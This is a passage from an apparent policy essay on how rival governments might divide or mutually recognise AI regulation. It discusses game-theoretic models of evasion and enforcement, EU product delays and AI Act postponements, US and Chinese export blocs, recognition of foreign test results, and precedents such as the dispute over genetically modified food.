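Companies may also break rules, and governments may let them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include both possibilities in a game described in their summary of their article *AI regulation* (2025). A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company complies or evades. If a company evades, the government can tolerate the evasion or enforce its rules, perhaps by extending them to conduct abroad. Finally, the company can withdraw from the market. A country can therefore end up with no regulation, with companies that comply and adapt their products, with partial evasion, or without some of the products.

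An example with invented numbers shows how the later steps affect the earlier ones. Suppose a model is worth 10 to its developer and 6 to a country's public, but causes harm of 5 to the country unless the developer complies. Enforcement costs the government 3. If compliance costs the developer 4, it would rather comply than leave. The country then gets 6 − 3 = 3 if the government enforces its rules and 6 − 5 = 1 if it tolerates noncompliance, so the government would enforce. The developer expects this and complies from the start.

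If compliance costs 12, the developer would leave as soon as the government enforced the rule. The country would lose the model and still pay for enforcement, for a total of −3. Tolerating the evasion gives the country 1, so the government does not enforce the rule, and the developer, expecting this, ignores it. The government would enforce the rule only if the harm were greater than 9.

In August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the enforcement powers that Stan describes. Its threat to restrict a model's access to the market is credible only if Europeans would rather lose the model than tolerate a breach of the rules. The threat is more credible when other developers sell models that are nearly as good.

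Lancieri and colleagues then add more countries to the game, which compete for companies and investment and sometimes try to export their values. Companies play governments off against each other and may *capture* a regulator, meaning they get it to serve their interests instead of the public's. The game has four possible global outcomes.

| Global outcome | How it comes about | What it means for a division |
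|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments regulate at home and accept some evasion | The closest match to a peaceful division |
| International harmonisation | Differences become so costly that governments align their rules or recognise each other's | Less need for one |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's rules worldwide | Governments keep their powers, but one of them sets the rules in practice |
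| Global fragmentation | Governments insist on full control whatever the cost | A division that is expensive and often hostile |

Lancieri and colleagues forecast *strategic fragmentation*, in which governments insist on independence where it matters most to them, such as over computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where this brings real economic benefits, probably within blocs of friendly countries. They think worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect are both unlikely in the short to medium term. They most fear that companies will get governments to converge on weak rules.

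Events since 2025 fit Lancieri and colleagues' forecast fairly well, especially in that America and China have separate rules but hold a narrow dialogue on risk. The forecast was less accurate about America. They took the proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules as a sign of the country's direction, but states have since passed their own safety laws.

Their article also describes a trade-off that governments would face under any division, between fragmentation and *regulatory arbitrage*, in which companies escape strict rules by using lax jurisdictions. A government that wants to stop all arbitrage will have to pursue companies abroad, where it will probably come into conflict with another regime. Peaceful division therefore requires governments to tolerate some evasion, which will be harder if the evasion is dangerous.

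### Products that reach Europe late

Much of the evidence that strict rules drive AI away from Europe concerns products released there late or not at all. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* gives several examples. Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Its chatbots reached WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram there 18 months later than in the United States. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, arrived nine months late, at first only in some member states.

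*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in July 2026, examines how common such delays are across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's release in the EU and the UK with its release in the US, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

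Of the 375 releases, companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers report 68 cases, apparently counting a release twice if it was affected in both markets. They tentatively attribute 56 of these mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

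The comparison with Britain is probably the best evidence that regulators cause delays. The UK has broadly the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU enforcing its law more aggressively and being slow to explain how it applies to language models. If this is right, a government could get models sooner without weakening its law by telling developers earlier what the law requires.

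However, the companies also had some choice. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, far more than the average for all four companies, although the same law applied to them all. The Center for European Policy Analysis reports that many European policymakers believe American companies delay products to make a political point. The companies say they are being prudent. This is hard to settle from public sources, because the companies wrote many of them. A delay may also mean that the rules are working. The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb maintain that developers should make products that protect Europeans' safety and privacy.

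Delays also became less common over time. GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, and suggests that companies had built up compliance teams and regulators had clarified the rules. Even earlier, the EU rarely lacked access to the best model. The study found one such gap, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 Opus web app there 71 days late, although developers could use the model through its programming interface from the start. The companies were adapting to the EU market and staying in it. By September 2026, more than 180 million people in the EU were using ChatGPT, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐盟監管枷鎖拖累AI發展* (何, 2026).

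### Companies that leave

The same report cites a more worrying figure from an ITIF-affiliated think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, which says that about 30% of Europe's most promising start-ups and growing companies have moved away and that strict, complicated regulation is a main reason.

The figure closely resembles one in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which counted highly valued start-ups that had moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. If it is the same figure, the AI Act can't have caused the moves, because the Act did not exist yet. Start-ups also move to be near investors and customers.

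Rules can still slow down the companies that stay. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey by The App Association, a trade group, in which nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their product development. But 44% of small American companies said the same, so Europe's stricter rules could explain at most the difference of 16 percentage points. The companies surveyed also have an interest in lighter regulation.

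Differences between regimes may harm small companies more than strictness does. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that when rules diverge, only large companies may be able to afford to operate everywhere. If it costs €1 million to work out and meet a new country's requirements, a company with €10 million in revenue spends 10% of it, while one with €10 billion spends 0.01%. Large developers might therefore benefit from a division even while complaining about it.

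### Why the EU postponed its rules

The EU's delay of parts of its AI Act could be evidence of a race to the bottom. On 29 May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028.

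One official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply, so the EU had a reason to wait even if no other country was competing with it.

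The EU left its duties on general-purpose models in place, and the amendment added new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December. Those duties bind frontier developers most, so the EU would have relaxed them if it had mainly wanted to attract those developers. Worry about competitiveness probably made politicians more willing to delay, but the delay mostly helped companies that build or use AI for particular tasks, many of them European.

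The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes research that calls the changes to the EU's rules a "partial retreat". The researchers see a "rigidity trap", in which rules that took years to negotiate are hard to adjust but not hard to remove. Any regime that writes detailed requirements for a fast-moving technology into law faces this danger. It also makes a division of the world between regimes harder to agree on, because other governments can't be sure which European rules will still exist in two years.

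### Austria's offer to Anthropic

In June 2026 Austria tried to attract a frontier developer without offering it weaker rules. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, proposing that the EU explore hosting Anthropic. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reports that he offered "legal certainty, market access, capital" and compatible values. According to The Decoder, Pröll pointed out that the US order curbing AI access had cut off a single market of 450 million people overnight.

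The offer reverses the race to the bottom. A developer may accept strict rules if they are predictable, and may fear a government that regulates little but can shut down a product without warning. In the payoffs used earlier, this is like comparing a guaranteed compliance cost of 3 with a one-in-five chance of losing 20. The average loss from the second is 4, so the stricter country is the better choice even for a company that doesn't mind risk.

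But the letter shows only what Austria thought would attract Anthropic. Pröll did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, local data storage, a financial stake or something else, and he acknowledged that people would doubt it could be done. Washington had lifted the restrictions by mid-July, according to White's report for IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. That removed the immediate reason to move. The EU's promise of legal certainty was also somewhat awkward, since the EU had changed the AI Act's timetable only a month earlier.

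Anthropic's models might have remained under US government control even with a European office, because the company would still have had American staff and investors and needed American chips. To escape that control, Anthropic would have had to move nearly everything, and the US government would have had strong reasons to stop it. Frontier developers are therefore much less mobile than people who predict a race to the bottom assume, at least while a few countries control what developers need.

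The proposal also conflicted with laws the Commission had proposed earlier in June to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and chip industries. The Next Web contrasts the proposal with the EU's usual preference for domestic companies such as the French developer Mistral. Hosting Anthropic might have given Europeans better models sooner, but it would have hurt the companies those laws were meant to help.

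### Whether weaker rules buy security

Governments may weaken rules to beat a rival even when no company threatens to leave. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight in the hope that faster development will make it more secure. He argues that the policy fails to provide that security because it rests on three false premises.

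The policy assumes that a technological lead lasts. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The policy also assumes that regulation greatly slows innovation. Abiri disputes this partly with research on environmental rules, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Finally, the policy assumes that speed without safeguards adds more security than it takes away. Abiri thinks such speed makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control.

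The evidence for the first point is weaker than it looks because the figures compare public chatbots, and developers keep some of their best models in-house. Although most leads disappear within a year, a six-month lead could be decisive if the leader used its models to build better ones faster than its rival could catch up.

A better reply starts from Abiri's own claim that capabilities spread. If a dangerous ability will soon reach everyone, a country that restrains only its own developers delays the danger slightly and may fall behind. Regulating alone might therefore add little security, even though giving up regulation adds none. Abiri could answer that some rules help a country whatever its rivals do. Protecting models from theft preserves a lead, and screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a weapon. But as with Sheehan's parallel approach, acting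 alone works better for quick precautions than for a long pause, which would still need an agreement between rivals.

### The contest for other countries

Most countries will not build frontier models or write complete AI rulebooks of their own, so the large regimes compete for their business and support. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages that include chips, models, security and applications, and the government can support these packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order also aims to have other countries adopt American standards and governance models.

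A second American initiative, Pax Silica, is meant to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it had 24 signatories after a summit in late June, including the EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and Argentina. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a growth-focused approach to AI. The EU joined this American-led group in the same month that an American order cut Europeans off from two models, which suggests that the EU needed the supply chains too much to stay out.

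China is promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. China has also released a collection of AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan on AI cooperation that covers computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

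The Pax Silica declaration is nonbinding and mainly concerns supply chains, while the Chinese plan is for a permanent organisation. Comparing 24 signatures with 29 is therefore a poor way to judge who is winning, and neither number shows how many countries will use American or Chinese safety rules.

Many countries care more about getting AI than about whose safety rules come with it. Tanner and colleagues report that before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN's scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A country with little computing power has good reason to accept help from both countries.

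A follower country can also choose its suppliers and its rules separately. A ministry in Nairobi could buy American cloud services, run a Chinese open-weight model for routine work, and copy parts of the AI Act because the text is detailed and ready to use. Mixing suppliers protects the ministry against being cut off, a danger that became more obvious after the June order. It also gives the ministry some bargaining power, since each supplier knows it could lose business to the other. However, officials must do extra work to understand several systems and make them function together.

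### Whether countries must choose a side

A division can survive this contest more easily if countries can belong to both blocs. Suppose ten countries each join one of two AI blocs, with five preferring one bloc and five the other. Each country gets 3 points for joining the bloc it prefers, and 1 point for each other member of its bloc because members can share tests, software and trained staff.

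When each bloc has five members, a country gets 3 + 4 = 7 by staying and 5 by switching, so none switches. If pressure makes two countries switch blocs, each country left behind gets 3 + 2 = 5 by staying and 7 by switching, so the rest will follow. But if countries could join both blocs, each would get 3 + 9 = 12, minus the burden of working with two systems, whichever bloc the others joined. Two departures would then no longer cause the remaining members to leave.

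The American export packages could therefore cause instability if Washington refused to sell chips to countries that also used Chinese models. Chinese loans or computing power could do the same if countries had to promise to avoid American models in return. An exclusive offer might win a country over, but it would also make each side fear that losing one country could mean losing many, and give it more reason to interfere in how other countries govern AI.

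The United States and the EU already try to influence other countries' rules. Abiri describes American pressure on allies to regulate less. According to Uuk, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections in November 2026, hoping that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make agreement more likely. Virkkunen said that the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

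A pact that countries are free to refuse need not destabilize a division between rival regimes, and might even give them shared minimum standards. Threatening a third country's trade because of its AI rules would destabilize the division, because that country would lose the right to govern its own market and the rival power would have reason to respond with its own threats.

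## Mutual recognition of rules, tests and regulators

Under *mutual recognition*, rival regimes accept products or test results approved under each other's systems. This can help countries that buy from both sides, as well as developers, who don't have to repeat the whole approval process in every market. Each government keeps its own rules at home but relies on foreign officials to protect its people, which is hard to accept for governments that doubt each other's judgement.

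### What a government can recognise

When a Californian developer wants to sell a model in Germany, the EU could rely on American work in four ways, which people often confuse.

The EU could recognise American *rules*, so that any model meeting California's SB 53 could be sold in Germany even if it fell short of the AI Act. It could recognise only American *test results*, keeping its own limit on how much a model may help someone make a pathogen but accepting the measurement made by CAISI, the American federal testing centre. It could recognise an American *testing body*, for example by authorising a Boston laboratory to certify products against EU rules and agreeing in advance to accept its certificates. Or the European Commission could issue an *equivalence decision*, its own finding that American rules are good enough. This has much the same effect as recognising the rules by treaty, but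 the United States promises nothing in return and the Commission can change its mind. The EU already makes such decisions about other countries' protection of personal data.

| What the EU recognises | Who bears the risk if the Americans err | How the EU can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | People in the EU, where officials no longer apply their own standard | Give notice under the agreement, or use an emergency clause if there is one |
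| Test results | People in the EU, though EU officials still decide whether a result is good enough | Reject a report, repeat the test or leave the agreement |
| Testing bodies | People in the EU, for every certificate the body issues until somebody notices | Withdraw the body's authorisation |
| Equivalence of the other system | People in the EU; American developers also risk losing access suddenly | Revoke its own decision |

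In every case, the importing country's public is exposed to mistakes by foreign officials it can't vote out. Its own regulator can do more about those mistakes in some cases than in others.

Recognising a standard is different from recognising *conformity assessment*, the testing and certification that show a product meets a legal requirement. In *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005) write that analysts pay too little attention to this difference. A "traditional" recognition agreement covers only conformity assessment, while an "enhanced" one also rests on standards that the two sides share or consider equivalent.

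The traditional kind looks easier for rivals because neither has to approve of the other's rules, but it saves less work than it seems to. The Boston laboratory would have to learn European rules as well as American ones, and the developer would still pay for both sets of tests and perhaps for two versions of its product. In 2004 the European Commission reviewed several of these agreements, including one with the United States, and concluded that the traditional kind had proved unattainable. This is discouraging for AI because rivals who disagree about standards can't easily sign the enhanced kind.

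### From a French liqueur to managed recognition

The most famous case of mutual recognition is *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), which concerned a French blackcurrant liqueur. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, but cassis contained between 15% and 20%. A German importer challenged the rule and won. The European Court of Justice held that a minimum alcohol content was an illegal barrier to trade when Germany applied it to drinks lawfully made and sold in another member state.

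Germany said it was protecting consumers, but it could have done this with a label stating the alcohol content, which would have restricted trade less. This reasoning led to a general presumption that a product lawfully sold in one member state can be sold in the others, unless the importing state shows a good reason to keep it out.

The logic of *Cassis* suits AI rules that protect users, such as a duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, much better than rules against harm to third parties. A label works when the person at risk is the one who reads it. A shopper who dislikes weak liqueur can put the bottle back, but a warning on a model that is good at hacking does not protect a hospital from a criminal who uses the model to attack its computers.

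Germany also had to obey the court. Outside the EU, judges have less power to make governments accept products they consider unsafe. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe a World Trade Organization ruling that the EU had to accept American beef from cattle treated with hormones, although it had banned the practice at home. The EU kept its ban and put up with retaliatory American tariffs. No tribunal is likely to have more success making Beijing or Brussels accept an AI model it considers dangerous.

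Governments that recognise each other voluntarily usually attach conditions. The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaidis calls this *managed mutual recognition*, and treats it as a contract that can't cover every eventuality. The importing country promises market access and the exporting country promises to supervise its producers properly, but neither can be sure the other will keep its promise. Four conditions make the contract safer.

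Before governments recognize each other's rules, they check that their systems are roughly equivalent. Where a product could harm outsiders, they often need a shared minimum close to the strictest country's rules. They also limit the scope, perhaps beginning with one kind of product and adding others as confidence grows. An agreement on AI might cover tests of whether a system can help someone make biological weapons, but leave out political speech.

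Countries keep watching each other after a mutual recognition agreement takes effect. *Trust and Mutual Recognition in the Services Directive*, a legal study of the EU's rules on services, takes up Nicolaidis's suggestion that "mutual monitoring" and "reciprocal spying" stop states from cheating. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, has testing bodies review each other and forbids countries to repeat the tests those bodies have done.

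Finally, each government keeps a right to withdraw, which is useful only if withdrawal still protects people. The EU could quickly block a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model that thousands of Europeans had already downloaded. Recognising foreign approval of an open-weight model is therefore closer to permanent, and a cautious government would want much better evidence first.

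### Why rivals find recognition difficult

The case against recognition between rival AI regimes can be put in four steps:

1. A government should accept a foreign approval only if it trusts the foreign system to keep out products that it would itself consider too dangerous.
2. It can have this trust only if it believes that the foreign standard is adequate and that officials apply it properly.
3. Governments want to divide authority over AI because they disagree about which standards are adequate.
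4. The governments with the most to gain from recognition are therefore the least able to grant it.

Even close partners run into this problem. In the early 2000s the European Commission proposed that companies providing services across the EU should mostly follow the rules of their home country. Opponents from across the political spectrum saw this as a threat to the social order of the countries where the companies would work, and the admission of ten new members with different economies had increased their worry. The United States and China lack the shared court, parliament and large body of law that EU members had.

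But rivals don't disagree about everything, so the third step is too sweeping. The United States and China could recognise each other's tests of whether an AI model will help with weapons without trusting each other on political speech.

The second step is true of recognising rules but only partly true of recognising test results. Suppose an American laboratory finds that a model raises volunteers' success rate at a biological task by 20 percentage points. If the EU allows a rise of 10 points and the United States allows 30, the EU will reject the model and the United States will approve it, and both can rely on the same measurement. They need to agree that the laboratory is honest and competent and that it ran a suitable test, but they don't need to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

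The EU can partly check a laboratory's honesty by repeating some of its tests. Suppose a laboratory gains 5 by passing a model that should have failed, and loses 40 if the EU catches it and stops recognising its results. If the EU repeats one test in ten, and a repeat always exposes a false result, the laboratory's average loss from cheating is 4, which is less than it gains. If the EU repeats one in five, the average loss rises to 8 and outweighs the gain. Recognition would still save the EU four-fifths of the testing. This deterrent fails if the laboratory's government orders it to cheat and covers its losses, which is a realistic worry when the model belongs to a national champion.

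Cambien (2017) argues that trust and recognition are distinct, and that trust is more fundamental. But according to the study of the services rules, common legislation can produce trust as well as depend on it, so trust does not always have to come first. Two governments could begin with a few shared tests, get used to each other's laboratories, and recognise more later. This would take years, and the tests would have to keep changing as models improved.

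### What the EU's AI Act allows

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a body established in a non-EU country may do the work of a *notified body*, an organisation authorised to check products against EU law. The EU must first have concluded an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under Recital 127, the European Commission should also actively explore ways to recognise assessment results from abroad and "in particular pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements".

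Under traditional mutual recognition, a laboratory in Seoul could certify that a Korean hiring system met European requirements, but the EU would not accept the system merely because it met Korean ones.

Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, while the duties on general-purpose models are in a separate chapter. Agreements under Article 39 would therefore not require the EU to accept foreign tests of frontier models.

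The EU doesn't appear to have signed any mutual recognition agreements under the AI Act yet, though the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence. It has had little reason to hurry, because it postponed most of its high-risk rules. When it amended the Act, it also acknowledged that member states had been late in setting up their conformity assessment systems. It can hardly judge whether a foreign assessment body is as good as a European one before the European ones are in place.

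International certificates don't fill the gap. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers the organisation and not any particular product. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), researchers assessed a system that reads emotions from faces themselves, using a detailed catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They concluded that neither this assessment nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would satisfy the Act. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* proposes issuing two certificates, one for the company's management and one for the product. It notes that two international networks, the IAF and ILAC, already help countries rely on each other's certifiers and laboratories in other fields, but would have to extend this work to AI.

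Laboratories also need to measure the same thing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, warns that evidence from adversarial tests and benchmarks is hard to verify or reproduce because evaluators haven't standardised their methods. Where the law lets developers assess themselves, there is no independent laboratory to recognise, and a government that accepted the result would be trusting a foreign company with an interest in passing.

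A government can't judge whether another country's AI rules are equivalent to its own if it can't read them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security, where governments frequently regulate AI through unpublished instruments.

### What the AI institutes share

The closest thing to a forum for recognising tests of frontier models is a network of government bodies that evaluate AI. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By December 2025 it had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

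The members share methods and have tested models together, including in a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises a 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They left open how much to publish when describing a test might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

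None of this commits a member to accept another member's results. If the British institute found that a model was safe enough to release, the EU's AI Office could still demand its own evaluation. The network isn't designed to approve models, and some of its members have no power to keep a model off the market.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, predicts that developers will resist giving each institute access in a different way and undergoing repeated tests that produce the same evidence. It also suggests that institutes might specialise, for example with one studying the inner workings of models while another tests for biological risks. Specialisation could lead to recognition without a formal agreement. If Britain stopped doing its own biological tests because Japan did them better, British officials would have to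 rely on Japanese results.

But this would probably work only among friendly countries. The members are mostly allies, and even they have not agreed to be bound by each other's findings. A test of whether recognition can work between rivals would have to include China.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a Chinese-led project with international contributors, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August 2026. One indicator covers "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity". Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for it. More than half had such arrangements for taking part in international bodies, making standards work together and sharing evaluation methods.

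The contrast fits the network's record of governments finding it easier to talk about tests than to rely on them. But the figure is rough, because the indicator combines recognition with two quite different things. A country that recognised no one else's certificates might still score well because it was good at pursuing companies abroad. The ratings also describe each country's readiness, so they don't show which countries accept which others' approvals.

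The World Internet Conference also points out that two honest laboratories may disagree because one tests what a model can do without its safeguards, while the other tests what it can still do with them in place. It wants evaluators to distinguish these tests and state the limits of each. Otherwise, a government might take a result about a well-guarded chatbot as evidence about a model whose safeguards any user could remove.

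### Certifying countries instead of models

If every jurisdiction had to judge every other, recognition would soon become unmanageable. Twenty jurisdictions would need 380 judgements, because each would have to assess the other 19. A common auditor could assess all 20 with one judgement each.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an auditor of this kind, which they call the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. The model is civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits each state's supervision of its airlines, and other states can bar airlines from countries that fall short. The proposal works roughly as follows:

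1. Countries with advanced AI industries regulate their own developers and help other countries build similar regulators.
2. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
3. The IAIO checks whether each jurisdiction has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
5. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
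6. In the strongest version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions to be certified at all.

In effect, members would hand their equivalence decisions to a common body. They would still write their own laws, as long as these met the minimum. One version of the minimum would require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them instead of paying for their own agency.

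Trager and colleagues leave the supervision of companies to national regulators partly because a state with leading developers won't want foreign inspectors to learn how those companies train their models. This makes the proposal easier for Washington to accept but harder for the IAIO to carry out, since it would have to judge whether American supervision worked without seeing much of what the Americans supervised. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, as governments sometimes pass intelligence to nuclear inspectors without revealing their sources. They accept that this would be less persuasive, and a rival would suspect that the standard suited the state proposing it.

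The import ban also goes beyond traditional trade rules, under which the importing country regulated the product and the exporting country regulated how companies made it. Nicolaidis and Shaffer recall that in the 1990s two international trade panels found that the United States could not ban tuna imports over fishing methods that killed dolphins. A later ruling let it ban shrimp caught without turtle-protection devices, subject to conditions. A ban on cars designed with uncertified AI would also depend on how the product was made, so its legality would be arguable. It would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't tell by inspecting a car which AI model helped design it.

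### If a major power stays out

The proposal relies on countries fearing the loss of trade more than they dislike the rules. Suppose a major power sells AI products worth 12 a year to IAIO members, and joining would cost it 7 in compliance and lost freedom. If every member enforced the import ban, it would join. If members that account for half of its sales made exceptions, it would lose only 6 by staying out, so it would refuse to join.

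Each member has a reason not to enforce the ban. Suppose enforcement costs a member 3 a year in products it can no longer buy. It would rather leave enforcement to the others, and if every member reasons this way, nobody enforces the ban. Trager and colleagues therefore consider making enforcement a condition of certification. If certification is worth 5 to the member in trade with the rest of the group, it will accept the loss of 3 to keep it. Enforcement would then continue unless members acted together to abandon it.

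But a major power can retaliate. If it imposed tariffs or withheld chips and the member lost a further 4, the member would lose 7 in total by enforcing the rules and would do better to give up its certificate. Each departure would also make certification less valuable to the remaining members. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key state could set off a series of departures and reduce the strong agreement to the weaker one, or end it altogether.

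The danger depends largely on which power refuses. If the United States did, members would have to ban many of the best models and a large share of the products built with them. Europeans objected strongly when an American order cut them off from two models in June 2026, and they would be unlikely to cut themselves off from American models altogether. Threatening to withhold chips would also have little effect, because the United States controls so much of the supply. President Trump's rejection of global AI regulation in November makes an American refusal a real possibility.

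If China refused, the members would have more leverage over chips than over models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so companies in certified countries can download them without any physical import. China also has a large home market, so its developers could survive losing some foreign customers. China has said it favours global rules, but it would probably want a large say in writing them.

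Trager and colleagues see this conflict of interests as the main difference from aviation and nuclear power, where the permanent members of the UN Security Council mostly wanted the same thing. They suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might persuade a major power to join, but two rivals with reserved seats could block each other's standards.

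Governments could instead begin with a club of friendly countries. Its members would trust each other more and could start sooner, but outsiders would have less reason to consider its standards legitimate. Trager and colleagues note that governments could combine the two approaches, with a few standards for everyone and stricter ones within the club.

The breadth of the standards matters as much as the number of members. A certificate that covered only dangers likely to cross borders, such as help with biological weapons or poor protection against theft, would leave each regime free to govern everything else, so a rival would concede little by accepting it. If the club also used certification to spread its views on speech or fundamental rights, the trade restrictions would be a way to impose one regime's rules on another. Beijing could respond by having its World AI Cooperation Organization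 issue its own certificates, and countries in between might have to choose which certificate to give up.

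## How earlier divisions have lasted

Governments had to decide whose rules would apply to food, medical devices, aircraft and personal data long before frontier AI. Some of the resulting divisions have lasted for decades, while others never worked. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argued that the outcome depends mainly on whether the governments with the largest markets agree. At the time, those were the United States and the European Union.

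### Drezner's four outcomes

*Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007), the Internet Governance Project's review of Drezner's book, sets out the four possible outcomes in his theory. Drezner describes most of the examples in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007).

| Outcome | United States and EU | Other countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | Agree | Mostly go along | Technical rules for the internet |
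| Club standards | Agree | Many object | Financial standards after the crises of the 1990s |
| Rival standards | Disagree | Split into two camps | Genetically modified food |
| Sham standards | Disagree | Want many different things | Rules on internet content |

Under club standards, the great powers write the rules in a small body where opponents can't block them, and press everyone else to comply. Sham standards are global principles that nobody can enforce.

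Great powers fail to agree on a common rule when its benefits are smaller than the *adjustment costs*, the costs of changing rules that people have already adapted to. Countries still use different electrical plugs, for example, because replacing every socket would cost far more than travellers spend on adapters. In the small model of two AI blocs, adjustment costs would be part of *d*, the loss from living under foreign rules. Drezner expects them to be highest in mature industries that can't easily move, such as farming, because people who can't leave an industry fight politically to protect it. If he is right, governments could agree on a common floor for AI more easily now than in ten years, when developers and regulators will have invested more in their own ways of working.

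The theory fits AI imperfectly. Drezner measures power by the size of a government's market, which would make the EU as strong as the United States. But the American order of June 2026 cut Europeans off from two of the best models, and the EU had no comparable models to withhold in return. There is also now a third great power, which means three relationships to manage instead of one. Bach (2007), in a review of *All Politics Is Global*, notes that Drezner considers two powers the most stable number for global regulation and expects more disagreement as countries such as China grow.

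A theory of how rival standards arise doesn't cover how long they will last, so it helps to look at different kinds of cases. Genetically modified food is Drezner's own example of rival standards, while aircraft certification is much closer to harmonisation. With medical devices and personal data, governments kept different rules and tried to make them work together.

### Genetically modified food

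American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Europeans were more suspicious of them, and food scandals in the 1990s made European governments stricter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation* (2009). American regulators generally wait for a significant problem to appear before acting, whereas the EU prefers to act earlier.

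In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a note from the American Society of International Law, they alleged that the EU had stopped approving GM products between October 1998 and August 2003. They also challenged bans in individual member states.

On 29 September 2006, the WTO panel reported that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium, which caused undue delay. The national bans also broke trade rules because no adequate risk assessment supported them, according to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). But the panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and the complainants had not challenged the EU's approval law itself. The Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, therefore concluded that countries could still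 regulate GM crops strictly.

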